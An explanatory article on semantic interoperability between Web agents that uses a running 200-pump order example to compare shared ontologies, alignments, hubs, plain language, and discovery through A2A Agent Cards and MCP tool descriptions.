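# Web agents with different ontologies: how they reach shared meaning, and the risks when they do not

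## Agents, ontologies and why they differ on the Web

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal for someone by choosing and taking actions, including sending messages to other agents. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Agents that meet on the Web often have different principals and designers, and the designers have usually sorted the same part of the world into different categories and named them differently. A purchasing agent at one company and a sales agent at another may both handle "orders" but apply different rules for when an order binds anyone to pay.

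Two generations of agents have run into this problem. Those of the 1990s and 2000s worked mostly from hand-written rules and symbolic logic. Most agents that companies build today are language-model agents, in which a large language model makes the decisions and ordinary software connects it to tools. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe the core of such an agent as a loop: the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. They do not count a program without that loop as an agent. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, define an agent more broadly as a computational entity that perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts towards a goal. Their definition fits both generations.

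### What an ontology contains

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. Computer scientists borrowed the word for the explicit accounts they build of the kinds of things in a domain, their properties and the relations between them. Gruber (2008), in *Ontology (Definition)*, repeats the widely cited definition from the early 1990s, "explicit specification of a conceptualization". The conceptualisation is the objects and relations someone presumes to exist in an area of interest, and the specification is the set of definitions for them.

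The literature on agents has a more formal version. Laera, Blacoe and colleagues (2007), in *Argumentation over Ontology Correspondences in MAS*, define an ontology as a tuple of five parts:

O = ⟨C, ≤C, R, ≤R, I⟩

C is a set of concepts and R a set of properties, and nothing belongs to both. The symbol ≤C stands for a partial order on the concepts, that is, a hierarchy in which one concept can fall under another, and ≤R does the same for the properties. I holds the individuals, the particular things that are instances of concepts and that properties link to one another. A company that buys pumps might use this small ontology:

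```
C   (concepts)            Product, Pump, Order, Organisation, Supplier
≤C  (concept hierarchy)   Pump ≤ Product;  Supplier ≤ Organisation
R   (properties)          involves, placedWith, hasItem, deliveryDate
≤R  (property hierarchy)  placedWith ≤ involves
I   (individuals)         order4471, supplier17, pumpP20, 2027-03-05
```

The individual order4471 is an Order. The property placedWith links it to supplier17, hasItem links it to pumpP20, and deliveryDate links it to 5 March 2027. The tuple has no separate place for plain values, so the date counts as an individual here. The hierarchies let a program draw conclusions that nobody entered. Since every Pump is a Product, pumpP20 is a product. The program can also conclude that order4471 involves supplier17, because placedWith is a subproperty of involves.

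The five sets alone do not settle what deliveryDate means. That takes definitions and constraints, which Gruber counts as part of an ontology. In his sense, an agent commits to an ontology when the statements it sends and accepts are logically consistent with those definitions and constraints; it may store its own knowledge in any form. Two agents can therefore commit to the same ontology and still mean different things by the same term. Suppose the only constraint on deliveryDate is that it falls after the day of the order. An agent that enters the day the goods leave the warehouse satisfies this constraint, and so does an agent that enters the day they arrive.

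A schema only states, in machine-readable form, which fields a message or record has and what values each may take. For example, the quantity must be a whole number and the delivery date must be a date. Gruber puts ontologies at the "semantic" level and database schemas at the "logical" or "physical" level. His example of the difference is the primary key, which identifies a row in a database but denotes nothing in the domain. The distinction is not sharp, though. Euzenat and Shvaiko (2014), in *Ontology matching tutorial*, count as ontologies everything from bare sets of terms through thesauri and database schemas to fully axiomatised theories, ordered by how precisely each specifies the meaning of its terms. An agent's vocabulary, the set of terms it uses in messages, may have no formal ontology behind it.

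### An order for 200 pumps

Suppose a buyer's agent orders 200 pumps from a supplier's agent that it has never dealt with. Each side describes orders in a sensible way, but the two descriptions are incompatible in four ways.

The mildest difference between ontologies is in the names they use. The buyer's agent gives each purchase an "order number", and the supplier's agent files the same number under "customer reference". Anyone who sees both records can fix this with one rule. *Common Problems*, a set of talk notes from W3C, the Web's technical standards consortium, calls this "not such a problem" because a rule can state that DocumentCreator is the same as Author.

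According to the same notes, the reverse case, where one name has two meanings, is a much bigger problem. It occurs twice in the pump order. The buyer uses "delivery date" for the day the pumps arrive at its site, while the supplier uses it for the day they leave its warehouse, about four days earlier. The buyer uses "authorised" to mean that its purchasing department has set aside the budget, though a manager still has to sign. The supplier takes it to mean that the buyer has committed to pay, so work on the order can start. Because the names match, neither agent has a reason to check whether the meanings differ.

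Ontologies also differ in granularity. The buyer's ontology has one concept, Pump, while the supplier's has separate concepts for a bare pump and a pump set with the motor fitted. If the buyer's agent requests "pumps", the supplier's agent needs to know which kind, but the buyer's agent has no terms to specify it. When the supplier's agent confirms 200 pump sets, the buyer's agent can correctly file them under Pump, but it loses the information that the motors are fitted.

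The last kind of difference concerns unstated units and assumptions. Suppose two agents agree on a price of 400 euros per pump for 200 pumps, but the buyer's figure includes freight and tax and the supplier's excludes both. The buyer expects to pay 80,000 euros. The supplier adds 3,000 euros for freight and 20 per cent tax on the pumps and freight, so its invoice comes to 99,600 euros, 19,600 more than the buyer expected.

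All four can end in a semantic mismatch, a case in which sender and receiver attach different meanings to the same message. To deal with them, somebody has to write down how the terms of one side relate to those of the other. The basic unit is the correspondence. Laera and colleagues write it as a tuple, given here with a small r so that the relation does not collide with the set of properties R:

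m = ⟨e, e′, n, r⟩

The entities e and e′ come from the two ontologies and may be concepts, properties or individuals. The relation r holds between them, for instance "equivalent to" or "broader than", and n is a degree of confidence that it does hold. An alignment is a set of such correspondences between two ontologies. (In writing on AI the word more often refers to whether a system pursues what people want, which is a different subject.) Part of an alignment for the pump order, with invented confidence values, could look like this:

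| Buyer's term | Relation | Supplier's term | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| orderNumber | equivalent to | customerReference | 0.80 |
| Pump | broader than | PumpSet | 0.90 |
| deliveryDate | equivalent to | deliveryDate | 0.99 |

A program that compares names will assign its highest confidence, close to certainty, to the correspondence between the two deliveryDate terms, even though that correspondence is false. Ontology Matching's *Terminology*, the glossary from Jérôme Euzenat and Pavel Shvaiko's textbook, defines a correspondence as a relation "holding, or supposed to hold" according to some algorithm or person, so a correspondence is a claim that can be wrong. The glossary reserves "mapping" for a directed alignment that takes each entity of one ontology to at most one entity of the other, but many authors, including Laera and colleagues, use "mapping" for a single correspondence.

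The tuple handles differences of name and granularity well, but a difference in units also needs a conversion, because "equivalent to" does not turn a net price into a gross one. The tuple also cannot represent an assumption that neither side wrote down, because that assumption is not an entity in either ontology.

### Channel, format and meaning

Agents can exchange messages without any trouble and still be in this position. Yuan and colleagues explain how by separating three layers of communication, which they draw from the way people talk. Two agents need a channel that carries the bytes from one to the other complete and unaltered. They need a common format, so that the receiver can tell which part of the message is the quantity and which the date. And they need to attach the same meaning to what the fields contain. Success in one layer gives no assurance about the next. The buyer's agent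 sends this order:

```json
{
  "type": "order",
  "order_number": "4471",
  "item": "pump P-20",
  "quantity": 200,
  "delivery_date": "2027-03-05",
  "price_per_item": 400,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "authorised": true
}
```

The connection is encrypted and the message arrives once, undamaged. The supplier's software checks it against the companies' shared schema. The message passes because every required field is there, the quantity is a whole number, the date is in year-month-day order and "authorised" is either true or false. The supplier's agent then starts work on an order that no manager at the buyer has signed. It picks bare pumps, books a lorry for 5 March and prepares an invoice for 99,600 euros. The buyer's agent has scheduled a crew to install the pumps on 5 March.

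Reid and colleagues describe a very similar case, which they call a silent failure. A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share one record: coffee, quantity 18, delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent reads it as 18 bags on 7 March and the supplier's agent as 18 crates on 3 July. The failure is silent because each agent acts on its own reading and nothing produces an error. A stricter schema would have helped here, since the year-month-day format in the pump order rules out confusing March with July, and a field for the unit would have distinguished bags from crates. But a designer can add such a field only for a difference somebody has already noticed, and no date format shows whether a date refers to arrival or dispatch.

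A message can also go wrong by leaving something out. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to book a ticket to New York. Any agent that follows the protocol can parse the request, but it doesn't specify the airport, date or class of service, so the receiving agent has to guess, ask or refuse. The pump order has the same gap where it names a pump but doesn't mention the motor.

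Agent communication protocols, the rules for the format, order and purpose of messages between agents, also give the least help at the third layer. Yuan and colleagues compared 18 protocols and found that most handle transport and message structure fairly well, but only a few provide explicit ways to clarify a request or verify its interpretation. They scored the protocols on their published specifications, so a particular product may do better than its protocol. But a partner's agent cannot count on that help, because it comes from code that one company wrote for itself.

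### Why no single ontology covers the Web

No one has the power to make every agent on the open Web use the same ontology. A manager can order this inside one company, and a group of trading partners can write common definitions into a contract. Laera and colleagues call a single, universally shared ontology impractical because it presupposes a standard vocabulary in an environment that agents join and leave freely. They also object that such an ontology takes no account of the concepts that future agents will need. More authority would not solve this second problem, because a committee that fixed the terms for pumps today could not include the distinctions of a leasing company that arrives next year and charges by the hour of operation.

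Designers who know the same facts may still build different ontologies because they have different purposes. The buyer's ontology has one concept for pumps because its purchasing department treats all pumps alike, while the supplier's has two because it stocks, prices and ships the two kinds separately. Neither ontology is mistaken. A merged ontology with every distinction that any participant needs would burden all of them with concepts that most never use, and one limited to the shared concepts would omit distinctions that some participants' businesses depend on.

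Confidentiality is another obstacle, though there is less direct evidence for it. A supplier has a reason not to publish its categories, because they can reveal its margins or how it ranks its customers. Reid and colleagues document a related problem. When agents from different organisations interact, neither side can inspect the design, configuration or running state of the other's agent, and each organisation's logs and monitoring stop at its own boundary. Whatever the motive, an outsider trying to reconcile the two models would see only the messages.

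Gruber reached a similar view by arguing that people design ontologies in a social context. On his page *Ontologies/Knowledge Sharing*, he says that the interview in which he made this argument predicted the failure of top-down standardisation. It also does not help much if every party publishes a careful ontology of its own. According to the description of Euzenat and Shvaiko's textbook, different parties in an open system will generally adopt different ontologies, so using them "just raises heterogeneity problems to a higher level". Someone still has to compare two parties' meanings of "delivery date", although good documentation makes this easier.

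### Why a shared natural language does not remove the problem

Language-model agents seem to avoid this problem because they can write to each other in ordinary English. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), which compares them with older agents, counts it as an advantage that they "do not need to share a rigid ontology". A buyer's agent can send a shop's agent a request in words. The claim is largely right when agents use different names for the same thing. For example, a language model can guess without a hand-written rule that a customer reference may be the buyer's order number.

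One name with two meanings is a harder problem, because a fluent reader can always find a plausible reading. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical power cut in which an agent that manages the electricity grid tells an agent that writes public announcements that a substation is now "stable". In the engineering sense, the substation is no longer about to fail but cannot yet carry a full load. In public relations, "stable" means fixed, so the second agent tells residents to resume normal use. Demand surges and the substation fails again. Both agents belong to one system under common control, so this kind of misunderstanding can happen within a single company.

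Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* that even agents built on the same base model can diverge after general training, through fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), different system prompts (the deployer's standing instructions) and updates made at different times. In their example, one agent tells another to flag "high-risk" cases. If the first counts any concern as high risk and the second counts only severe ones, the second leaves genuine threats unflagged while both appear to enforce the same policy.

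The researchers also produced such a divergence by fine-tuning two versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for content moderation. Each version was trained on 150 examples, with the labels distributed differently. Both used the same six terms, including "harmful", "spam" and "escalate", yet they contradicted each other 5.3 per cent of the time on new cases. This shows that agents can disagree even when they share a base model and a vocabulary. The figure does not indicate how often agents in commercial use disagree, because the researchers chose the training examples to create a difference.

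In the pump order, a difference in company usage is enough to make the agents interpret the delivery date differently. The buyer's system prompt states that goods must be on site by the delivery date, while the supplier's agent works from a warehouse manual that uses "delivery date" to mean the day of dispatch. Both agents may run on the same model, and each correctly applies the definition it has. A more capable model would follow its own principal's usage even more faithfully, but it still would not have received the document containing the other principal's definition.

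## Choosing between a common vocabulary, translation and plain language

Designers have four ways to help agents with different ontologies cooperate. They can give every agent the same ontology. They can agree on a common base and let each party extend it. They can translate between the existing ontologies, either directly between each pair of parties or through a shared intermediate vocabulary, called a hub. Or they can let the agents write in natural language and rely on a model to interpret it. Real systems mix these options. The pump order, for example, could use a common code for currencies, a shared base for orders, a translation for delivery dates and an English sentence about where to unload.

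### What each option requires and how it fails

With one common ontology, the parties must agree on every term before they exchange any messages. A standards body or the strongest company in a supply chain then maintains the definitions. A party whose business depends on a distinction that the ontology lacks must either stay out or record its data under the nearest term. The second option is worse because the messages still look correct. A shared file also does not guarantee a shared meaning, as the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards association, acknowledged in a footnote to its *Ontology Service Specification* (2001). Its hypothetical example is two programs with identical fruit ontologies, one of which treats fruits as solid objects while the other treats them as amounts of fruit stuff.

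A common base vocabulary needs much less agreement than a single vocabulary for everything. In *Semantic Resolution for E-Commerce*, Peng, Ivezic and colleagues reject a single vocabulary for open markets, as Laera and colleagues do, but argue that agents with no terms in common could not understand each other at all. In their example, a computer wholesaler asks a manufacturer for a quote on "PC_for_Gamers", a term from its own ontology. The manufacturer's agent doesn't know the term, so it asks for the definition. After a second round of questions, it has a description mostly in base terms, such as a memory size above 256, which it can compare with its catalogue. Each party maintains its own extension of the base, and the base rarely changes. The approach fails when the comparison leaves out the most important part of a local term's meaning. In the example, a desktop for professional use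 scores 0.9947 out of 1 as a match for the gaming PC, although its description lists no graphics card.

Parties that translate can keep their ontologies as they are, but they have to agree on which terms correspond. Software can propose these correspondences, and someone who knows both businesses should check them. Whoever owns an alignment must revise it whenever either ontology changes. The typical failures are a false correspondence, like the one between the two deliveryDate terms, and a correspondence that was true until one side changed its usage.

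Plain language requires only a channel and a language that both models handle. Nobody maintains a common vocabulary, but each company still maintains the prompts and documents from which its agent learns how the company uses words. When plain language fails, the model has usually picked a plausible but wrong reading, and no error appears. This problem is older than language models. In *KQML as an agent communication language*, Finin, Labrou and Mayfield gave the example of a physicist and a car enthusiast whose different ideas of velocity get in the way when they discuss "fast" cars.

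### Counting alignments

Direct translation among n parties with different ontologies requires an alignment for each pair, or n(n−1)/2 alignments in total. With a hub, each party aligns its ontology once, so n alignments are enough.

| Parties | Direct alignments, n(n−1)/2 | Alignments to a hub, n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 50 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 200 |

A hub also reduces maintenance. If one of the 50 parties revises its ontology, only its alignment to the hub needs checking, instead of 49 direct alignments. A fifty-first party needs one new alignment to join through the hub, instead of 50 direct ones.

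However, the formula overstates the hub's advantage. It leaves out the work of building the hub, and a change to the hub can affect all 50 alignments. It also counts every pair of companies, including those that never deal with each other. If each of the 50 companies trades with only four others, there are 100 pairs to align rather than 1,225, and the hub saves half the alignments instead of 96 per cent.

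Finin and Labrou (1999) describe an early hub arrangement in which each system has one translator between its own knowledge representation language and KIF, the Knowledge Interchange Format. KIF gave the systems a common way to write logical statements, but common terms had to come from separate shared ontologies.

### What a coarse hub loses

A hub can also destroy information that both ends have. Suppose the hub contains the single concept Pump. The supplier sells through a wholesaler, and both distinguish bare pumps from pump sets. Let f translate the supplier's terms into the hub's and g translate the hub's terms into the wholesaler's:

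```
f(BarePump) = Pump
f(PumpSet)  = Pump
g(Pump)     = BarePump or PumpSet?
```

Since g receives the same input in both cases, it must return the same output, and at least one of the two results will be wrong or too vague. Improving g cannot help, because the first step removed the distinction. A direct alignment between the supplier and the wholesaler would have kept it.

FIPA called an ontology "weakly translatable" into another when the translation works but can lose information. Its example translates a French ontology of fruit into an English one that has only apples, lemons and oranges. Lemons and oranges translate correctly and are still classed as fruit, but pears and grapefruit have no counterpart, and the grouping of citrus fruits is lost. Translation into a richer ontology may lose nothing, so translatability can be strong in one direction and weak in the other.

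A finer hub avoids the loss but brings back the burden of a large common ontology. It also forces the buyer to specify a kind of pump, even though its own ontology has no terms for the different kinds. An easier remedy is to send the original term along with the translated one, so that a recipient whose ontology includes the original can use it.

### KQML and FIPA-ACL

The first widely known languages for agents came from research on sharing knowledge between programs. One of them, KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), emerged in the early 1990s from a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its main idea was to separate a message's purpose from its content. A "performative" such as ask-one or tell marks the purpose, and the content can be in any language that sender and receiver both know.

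A KQML message could also name an ontology. *The KQML Language* gives the example of a query about IBM's share price labelled with the ontology NYSE-TICKS. The label was optional and could help software route the message. But KQML implementations ignored the content, except to find where it began and ended, so they could not check whether the sender and receiver meant the same thing by "price". Labrou and Finin, in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, write only that the named ontology "may provide additional information" for interpreting the content. They also describe KQML's lack of a semantics as a long-standing problem, which means that for years even the performatives had no exact definition.

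FIPA's Agent Communication Language, FIPA-ACL, was more precise. In its *ACL Message Structure Specification*, FIPA (2002) defined 13 fields, of which only the performative is mandatory. The buyer's agent could use nine of them to ask for an offer on the pumps:

```
(cfp
  :sender    (agent-identifier :name buyer-agent)
  :receiver  (set (agent-identifier :name supplier-agent))
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name supplier-agent)
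        (deliver pumpP20 200 20270305))
      (any ?x (and (= (price pumpP20) ?x) (< ?x 450))))"
  :language  fipa-sl
  :ontology  pump-trade
  :protocol  fipa-contract-net
  :conversation-id  buyer-agent-4471
  :reply-by  20270201T120000000Z)
```

| Field | What it tells the supplier's agent |
|---|---|
| performative (cfp) | The message is a call for proposals, so an offer or a refusal is a suitable answer |
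| sender, receiver | Which agent is asking, and which agent should answer |
| content | The action is to deliver 200 P-20 pumps on 5 March 2027, at some price x below 450 |
| language | The content follows the grammar of FIPA's own logical language, SL |
| ontology | "deliver", "price" and "pumpP20" have the meanings given in an ontology called pump-trade |
| protocol | The exchange follows a standard pattern of call, offers and acceptance |
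| conversation-id | Later messages with this identifier belong to the same negotiation |
| reply-by | The buyer's agent wants the next message by noon on 1 February |

The message leaves out `reply-to` (which redirects the answer to another agent), `encoding` (how the content is encoded), and `reply-with` and `in-reply-to` (which together link an answer to a particular question).

The date and the price are as ambiguous here as in the original pump order, because their meanings have to come from pump-trade and the ontology field holds only its name. If the supplier's agent does not recognise pump-trade, it can reply with the performative not-understood and give the unknown ontology as the reason. The *Communicative Act Library Specification*, which FIPA (2002) issued as a standard on the same day, includes almost exactly this case. It also made not-understood the one act that every compliant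 agent had to implement. This reply deals with an unfamiliar name, but it does not help when the agent recognises the name and its programmers took "deliver" to mean dispatch. Agents could even omit the ontology field where their community already had a common understanding of the ontology.

FIPA knew about this limit. Its *Ontology Service Specification* assumes that two agents who want to converse share an ontology for their subject. For other cases, it proposes an "ontology agent", which other agents could ask to translate expressions or find an ontology that both sides knew. The specification was experimental in 2001, and platforms did not have to include an ontology agent. An ontology agent could also reply that it was unable to translate and still comply. KQML and FIPA-ACL therefore mostly belong to the first option, a common vocabulary. They gave agents a way to refer to a shared ontology,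 but others had to provide it.

### Describing Web services formally

A second line of work aimed to supply those missing ontologies. DARPA's Agent Markup Language programme (DAML) helped produce DAML+OIL, a language for writing ontologies on the Web that became the W3C standard OWL. Two larger frameworks followed for describing what a Web service does, so that agents could find and combine services without a programmer.

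OWL-S built on OWL to describe services. Klusch, Kapahnke and colleagues explain in *Semantic Web Service Search* that a full description of this kind covers a service's inputs and outputs, the preconditions that must hold before it runs and the effects that hold afterwards. A supplier could state that its ordering service takes an order as input, requires a manager's signature as a precondition and creates a duty to deliver as its effect. A buyer's agent could then have found the disagreement about "authorised" by logical inference.

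WSMO, the Web Service Modeling Ontology, was a rival with a wider scope. According to *Contemporary Semantic Web Service Frameworks* (2012), it had its own family of languages, WSML, and an execution environment, WSMX. Its four main elements were ontologies, services, users' goals, and mediators. The mediators handled mismatches in terminology, process and protocol, so translation was part of the architecture from the start.

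Researchers built many tools on this foundation, and Klusch and colleagues list 23 programs that match requests to semantically described services. In a 2012 contest, the most precise program for OWL-S reached an average precision of 0.922 and took about 2.3 seconds per query. A faster one answered in an eighth of a second with a precision of 0.795. These results come from test collections. Around 2015, the public Web had tens of thousands of ordinary Web services but no central, authoritative directory of semantic ones. The research literature of the time shows no significant industrial use of WSML. W3C adopted a lighter approach, SAWSDL, as a standard. It adds references to ontologies to an ordinary service description but does not describe preconditions or effects.

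People close to the work disagreed about why companies held back. Uschold (2004), who worked at Boeing, thought it was too early, because most large companies were only beginning to try ordinary Web services. Camara Melgosa of Software AG thought companies were tired of overhyped products and unsure whether to commit to OWL-S or WSMO. Another contributor to the mailing-list discussion *OWL-S and Industry Adoption* said that services were a broader problem than ontology languages, with less shared understanding of the trade-offs.

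Later accounts put more weight on effort and on fit with the rest of the Web. *The Pragmatic Proof* (2015) notes that both frameworks were in practice tied to WSDL, a format for describing services as remote procedure calls, and that composing such services needed special software. Much of the Web had by then moved to simpler interfaces. *Semantic Description of Web Services* (2013) says the main limitation is that few services are freely offered and their descriptions are hard to obtain. Yuan and colleagues blame complexity and the effort of maintaining ontologies.

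Uschold's explanation fits 2004 but not 2015, when ordinary services were common but semantic ones still were not. The later explanations are more convincing. In all of them, the provider had to do the laborious work of describing a service before any agent existed that would read the description. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributed, and Klusch and colleagues say the balance of costs and benefits still needed study.

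### Why schema.org spread

Schema.org, a vocabulary for labelling the contents of Web pages, supports the explanation from incentives. Its labels let a program tell that a number is a price or that a name belongs to a product. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched it in 2011, and the Russian search company Yandex joined them later that year. A small steering group that includes representatives of the search companies oversees the vocabulary, while most discussion takes place in an open W3C community group. It has grown to roughly 800 types and 1,500 properties. According to Schema.org's website, more than 45 million Web domains used it in 2024, with over 450 billion labelled objects.

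The vocabulary is shallow, with a hierarchy of types and short English definitions but hardly any of the axioms that OWL-S relied on. A site owner can add a few lines to an existing page without learning logic or negotiating with anyone, and may get a more prominent search listing. A few large consumers of the data already existed, and they tolerated missing or untidy data.

Schema.org could settle part of the pump order. It has properties for the earliest and latest expected arrival of a parcel, and one that states whether a price includes value-added tax. Two of the misunderstandings would go away if both agents used them, but the vocabulary itself makes no property compulsory. Its order statuses, such as "processing" and "delivered", also don't show whether a manager at the buyer has signed. The adoption figures need care too, because they count pages that publish labels, mostly for search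 engines, where a misread label usually produces a bad listing rather than an unwanted delivery.

### One graph for all the agents

Language models have revived interest in a common vocabulary. *G2CP* (Ben Khaled and Monticolo, 2026) describes a maintenance system whose agents communicate through operations on a shared knowledge graph instead of sentences. The graph's nodes stand for things such as parts and faults, and its edges stand for relations between them. To get the repair procedure for a bearing, an agent sends an instruction to start at the node Part:B-4521 and follow the edges labelled "addressed_by". The receiver runs the operation and returns the piece of the graph it finds. Language models still read the user's question and write the final answer.

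The researchers compared this design with three others on 500 synthetic questions about a hydraulic press. All four used the same graph and models.

| Design | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Several agents, free text | 67% |
| One agent with all the instructions | 71% |
| Several agents, structured JSON messages | 74% |
| Several agents, graph operations | 90% |

The free-text team did worse than a single agent, which suggests that the conversation itself introduced errors. The researchers attributed 31 per cent of that team's failures to miscommunication. The gap between free text and graph operations was 23 percentage points, and fixed message fields closed only 7 of them. The graph design correctly diagnosed 18 of 21 real cases from two companies, while free text diagnosed 11. The models were GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, which are far behind those of late 2026, so the gap may be smaller today.

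The result depends on who owns the graph. Everyone must accept one account of what exists, and someone must build it, correct it and decide who may read and change it. Ben Khaled and Monticolo estimate that building a graph for a new domain takes 200 to 500 hours. For the hydraulic press, three technicians corrected 127 errors and added 89 missing edges. Inside one factory, a manager can order that work. The two companies in the trial each had their own graph, and the researchers leave use across organisations to future work. The experiment therefore shows how well agents communicate after somebody has reconciled the meanings, which is the difficult part for the buyer and the supplier. Even inside one factory, terms still need interpreting. One of the three failures on real cases arose because "intermittent noise" was too vague to link to a node.

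### Criteria for choosing

The choice depends more on how many parties trade with each other than on how many are in the market. Two companies with a long contract can write one direct alignment and check it line by line. A hub becomes worthwhile when each party deals with many others, provided it captures the distinctions they act on. Strangers who expect to deal only once can rarely justify the work of building either, so a public vocabulary supplemented by plain language is more realistic for them.

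Formal agreement on terms is worth the effort in stable domains. Currency codes and units of measurement change slowly, so a committee can define them once for everyone. Product ranges change every season, so they belong in local extensions.

The more harm an error could do, the less freedom a model should have to interpret the text, and the right amount can vary between fields in one message. If a model misreads a note about which gate the lorry should use, the driver loses ten minutes, but if it misreads "authorised", the supplier may start on an order that nobody has approved. Dates, prices and authority to commit money therefore need written definitions even where the rest of the message is free text. A2A and MCP, two common protocols for language-model agents, can carry both free text and defined fields, but neither provides those definitions.

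When confidentiality matters, it is better for each party to translate on its own side. A supplier that does its own mapping from private categories to a hub reveals only the hub terms it uses. A direct alignment usually requires at least one side to show its ontology to the other, and a shared graph puts the data in a common store, where access rules have to protect it. Plain language does not require anyone to publish a schema, but an agent that explains its terms in its own words may also reveal how its principal sets prices.

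## Describing an agent so that unfamiliar agents can find and use it

Before the buyer's agent can order pumps, it has to find the supplier's agent and learn what that agent can do. Two protocols matter most here. A2A (Agent2Agent), which Google released in April 2025, covers how one agent delegates work to another. MCP (Model Context Protocol), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, covers how an agent uses a tool, such as a database or an ordering function. An agent that accepts work through A2A will usually call MCP tools to carry it out (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*).

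### From publication to the first request

If the supplier uses A2A, it describes its agent in an Agent Card, a JSON file at a fixed path on its own website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. Ghumare advises leaving the card public and protecting only the address that takes requests, because new customers cannot discover a card that they need credentials to read. To hide some details from competitors, the supplier can put them in an extended card for logged-in clients.

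The fixed path only helps a buyer that already knows the supplier's domain name. To find out who sells pumps, the buyer needs an index. In 2025, the A2A Protocol documentation suggested registries for this but defined no standard way for software to query them. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, found no standard from anyone else for finding agents by what they can do. One public registry of A2A agents is a website that people can browse but programs cannot query.

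Several groups are building directories to fill this gap, each with its own format. Cisco runs the Agent Directory Service, which spreads its records over many servers and sorts agents by a taxonomy of more than 100 skills. The top-level categories include kinds of computing work, such as computer vision and security, so a pump supplier would depend more on the record's separate field for its line of business. The directory also doesn't read A2A cards directly.

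The Agent Registration and Discovery Protocol (ARDP), another draft, adds expiry dates and proof of ownership. An agent registers its address and capabilities for a limited time and signs the registration with a cryptographic key. The entry lapses if the agent stops renewing it, so buyers are less likely to find a supplier that has closed. Directories can share entries if their operators have agreed to trust each other. ARDP does not cover how agents communicate after one finds another. Clients can search it by capability, but Jimenez and colleagues do not class this as semantic search.

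Once the buyer's agent has the supplier's domain name, it downloads the card. The card lists one or more interfaces in the supplier's order of preference, each with an address, a transport and an A2A version, and the buyer's agent uses the first one it supports. The buyer's agent can detect later changes to the card only by downloading it again.

The buying agent then compares the card with what it needs. Ordinary code can check whether the two agents support the same data formats and login methods. The buyer's language model has to judge whether "industrial pumps" includes a P-20 with the motor fitted, relying on the supplier's description, keywords and sample requests. Ghumare likens the sample requests to product copy, and a buyer should read them that way, since the supplier wrote them to attract work.

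The first request can contain text, files or structured data, such as the JSON order for 200 pumps. The supplier's agent may answer at once or open a task that passes through states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed". The `INPUT_REQUIRED` state pauses the task until the buyer's agent supplies more information. The supplier's agent could use it to ask for an unloading address, but has no reason to ask about the delivery date, because the order already contains a date that makes sense to it.

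### What an Agent Card contains

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the fields of the version 1.0 card. In the table below, "machine-checked" means a program can test the form of the value, such as whether an address is valid, and "free text" means a person or a language model has to interpret the value.

| Field | Compulsory | Contents | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name`, `description` | Yes | What the agent is and does | Free text |
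| `version` | Yes | The agent's own version | Free text, usually a number |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Yes | Addresses, transports and A2A versions | Machine-checked |
| `capabilities` | Yes | Optional features and protocol extensions | Machine-checked, apart from descriptions of extensions |
| `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | Yes | Data formats, such as JSON or plain text | Machine-checked |
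| `skills`: `id` | Yes | An identifier for each skill | Machine-checked |
| `skills`: `name`, `description`, `tags` | Yes | What each skill does | Free text |
| `skills`: `examples` | No | Sample requests | Free text |
| `skills`: `inputModes`, `outputModes` | No | Data formats for one skill | Machine-checked |
| `securitySchemes`, `securityRequirements` | No | How clients log in | Machine-checked |
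| `signatures` | No | Digital signatures on the card | Machine-checked |
| `provider` | No | The organisation's name and website | Name is free text, address machine-checked |
| `documentationUrl`, `iconUrl` | No | Links | Machine-checked |

A valid signature shows who signed the card and that nobody has altered it since, but the description can still be false, which is a separate security problem.

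The supplier's card could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Pump sales agent",
  "description": "Sells industrial pumps to businesses.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "<HTTPS address of the agent>",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false },
  "defaultInputModes": ["application/json", "text/plain"],
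  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json", "text/plain"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "order-pumps",
    "name": "Order pumps",
    "description": "Takes authorised orders and confirms price and delivery date.",
    "tags": ["pumps", "orders"],
    "examples": ["Order 200 P-20 pumps for delivery on 5 March 2027"]
  }]
}
```

Nearly everything a program can check here concerns the connection. The business terms, such as authorised orders, price and delivery date, appear only in the free text, which doesn't define them. Yuan and colleagues write that each capability on a card includes clear input and output definitions, but a version 1.0 skill has no field for these definitions. A skill can list JSON as an accepted format, but not the fields the JSON should have.

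### What an MCP tool description contains

MCP's base protocol has no way to find a server. Clients get the address from their configuration or from a separate central registry, and after connecting they request a list of the server's tools. The version announced by Model Context Protocol (2026) lets clients keep that list for a period set by the server. If the supplier rewrites a tool's description, a buyer's agent may keep using the old wording until that period ends.

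The main fields of a tool are these, according to the documentation that Model Context Protocol (2025) published for the previous version and a later draft:

| Field | Compulsory | Contents | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | Yes | An identifier such as `place_order` | Machine-checked |
| `inputSchema` | Yes | The parameters and their types | Machine-checked, but can include free-text notes |
| `description` | No | What the tool does | Free text |
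| `title` | No | A name for people to read | Free text |
| `outputSchema` | No | The structure of the result | Machine-checked |
| `annotations` | No | Hints, for example that the tool only reads data | Machine-readable, but clients must distrust them unless they trust the server |
| `icons` | No | Images for display | Machine-checked |

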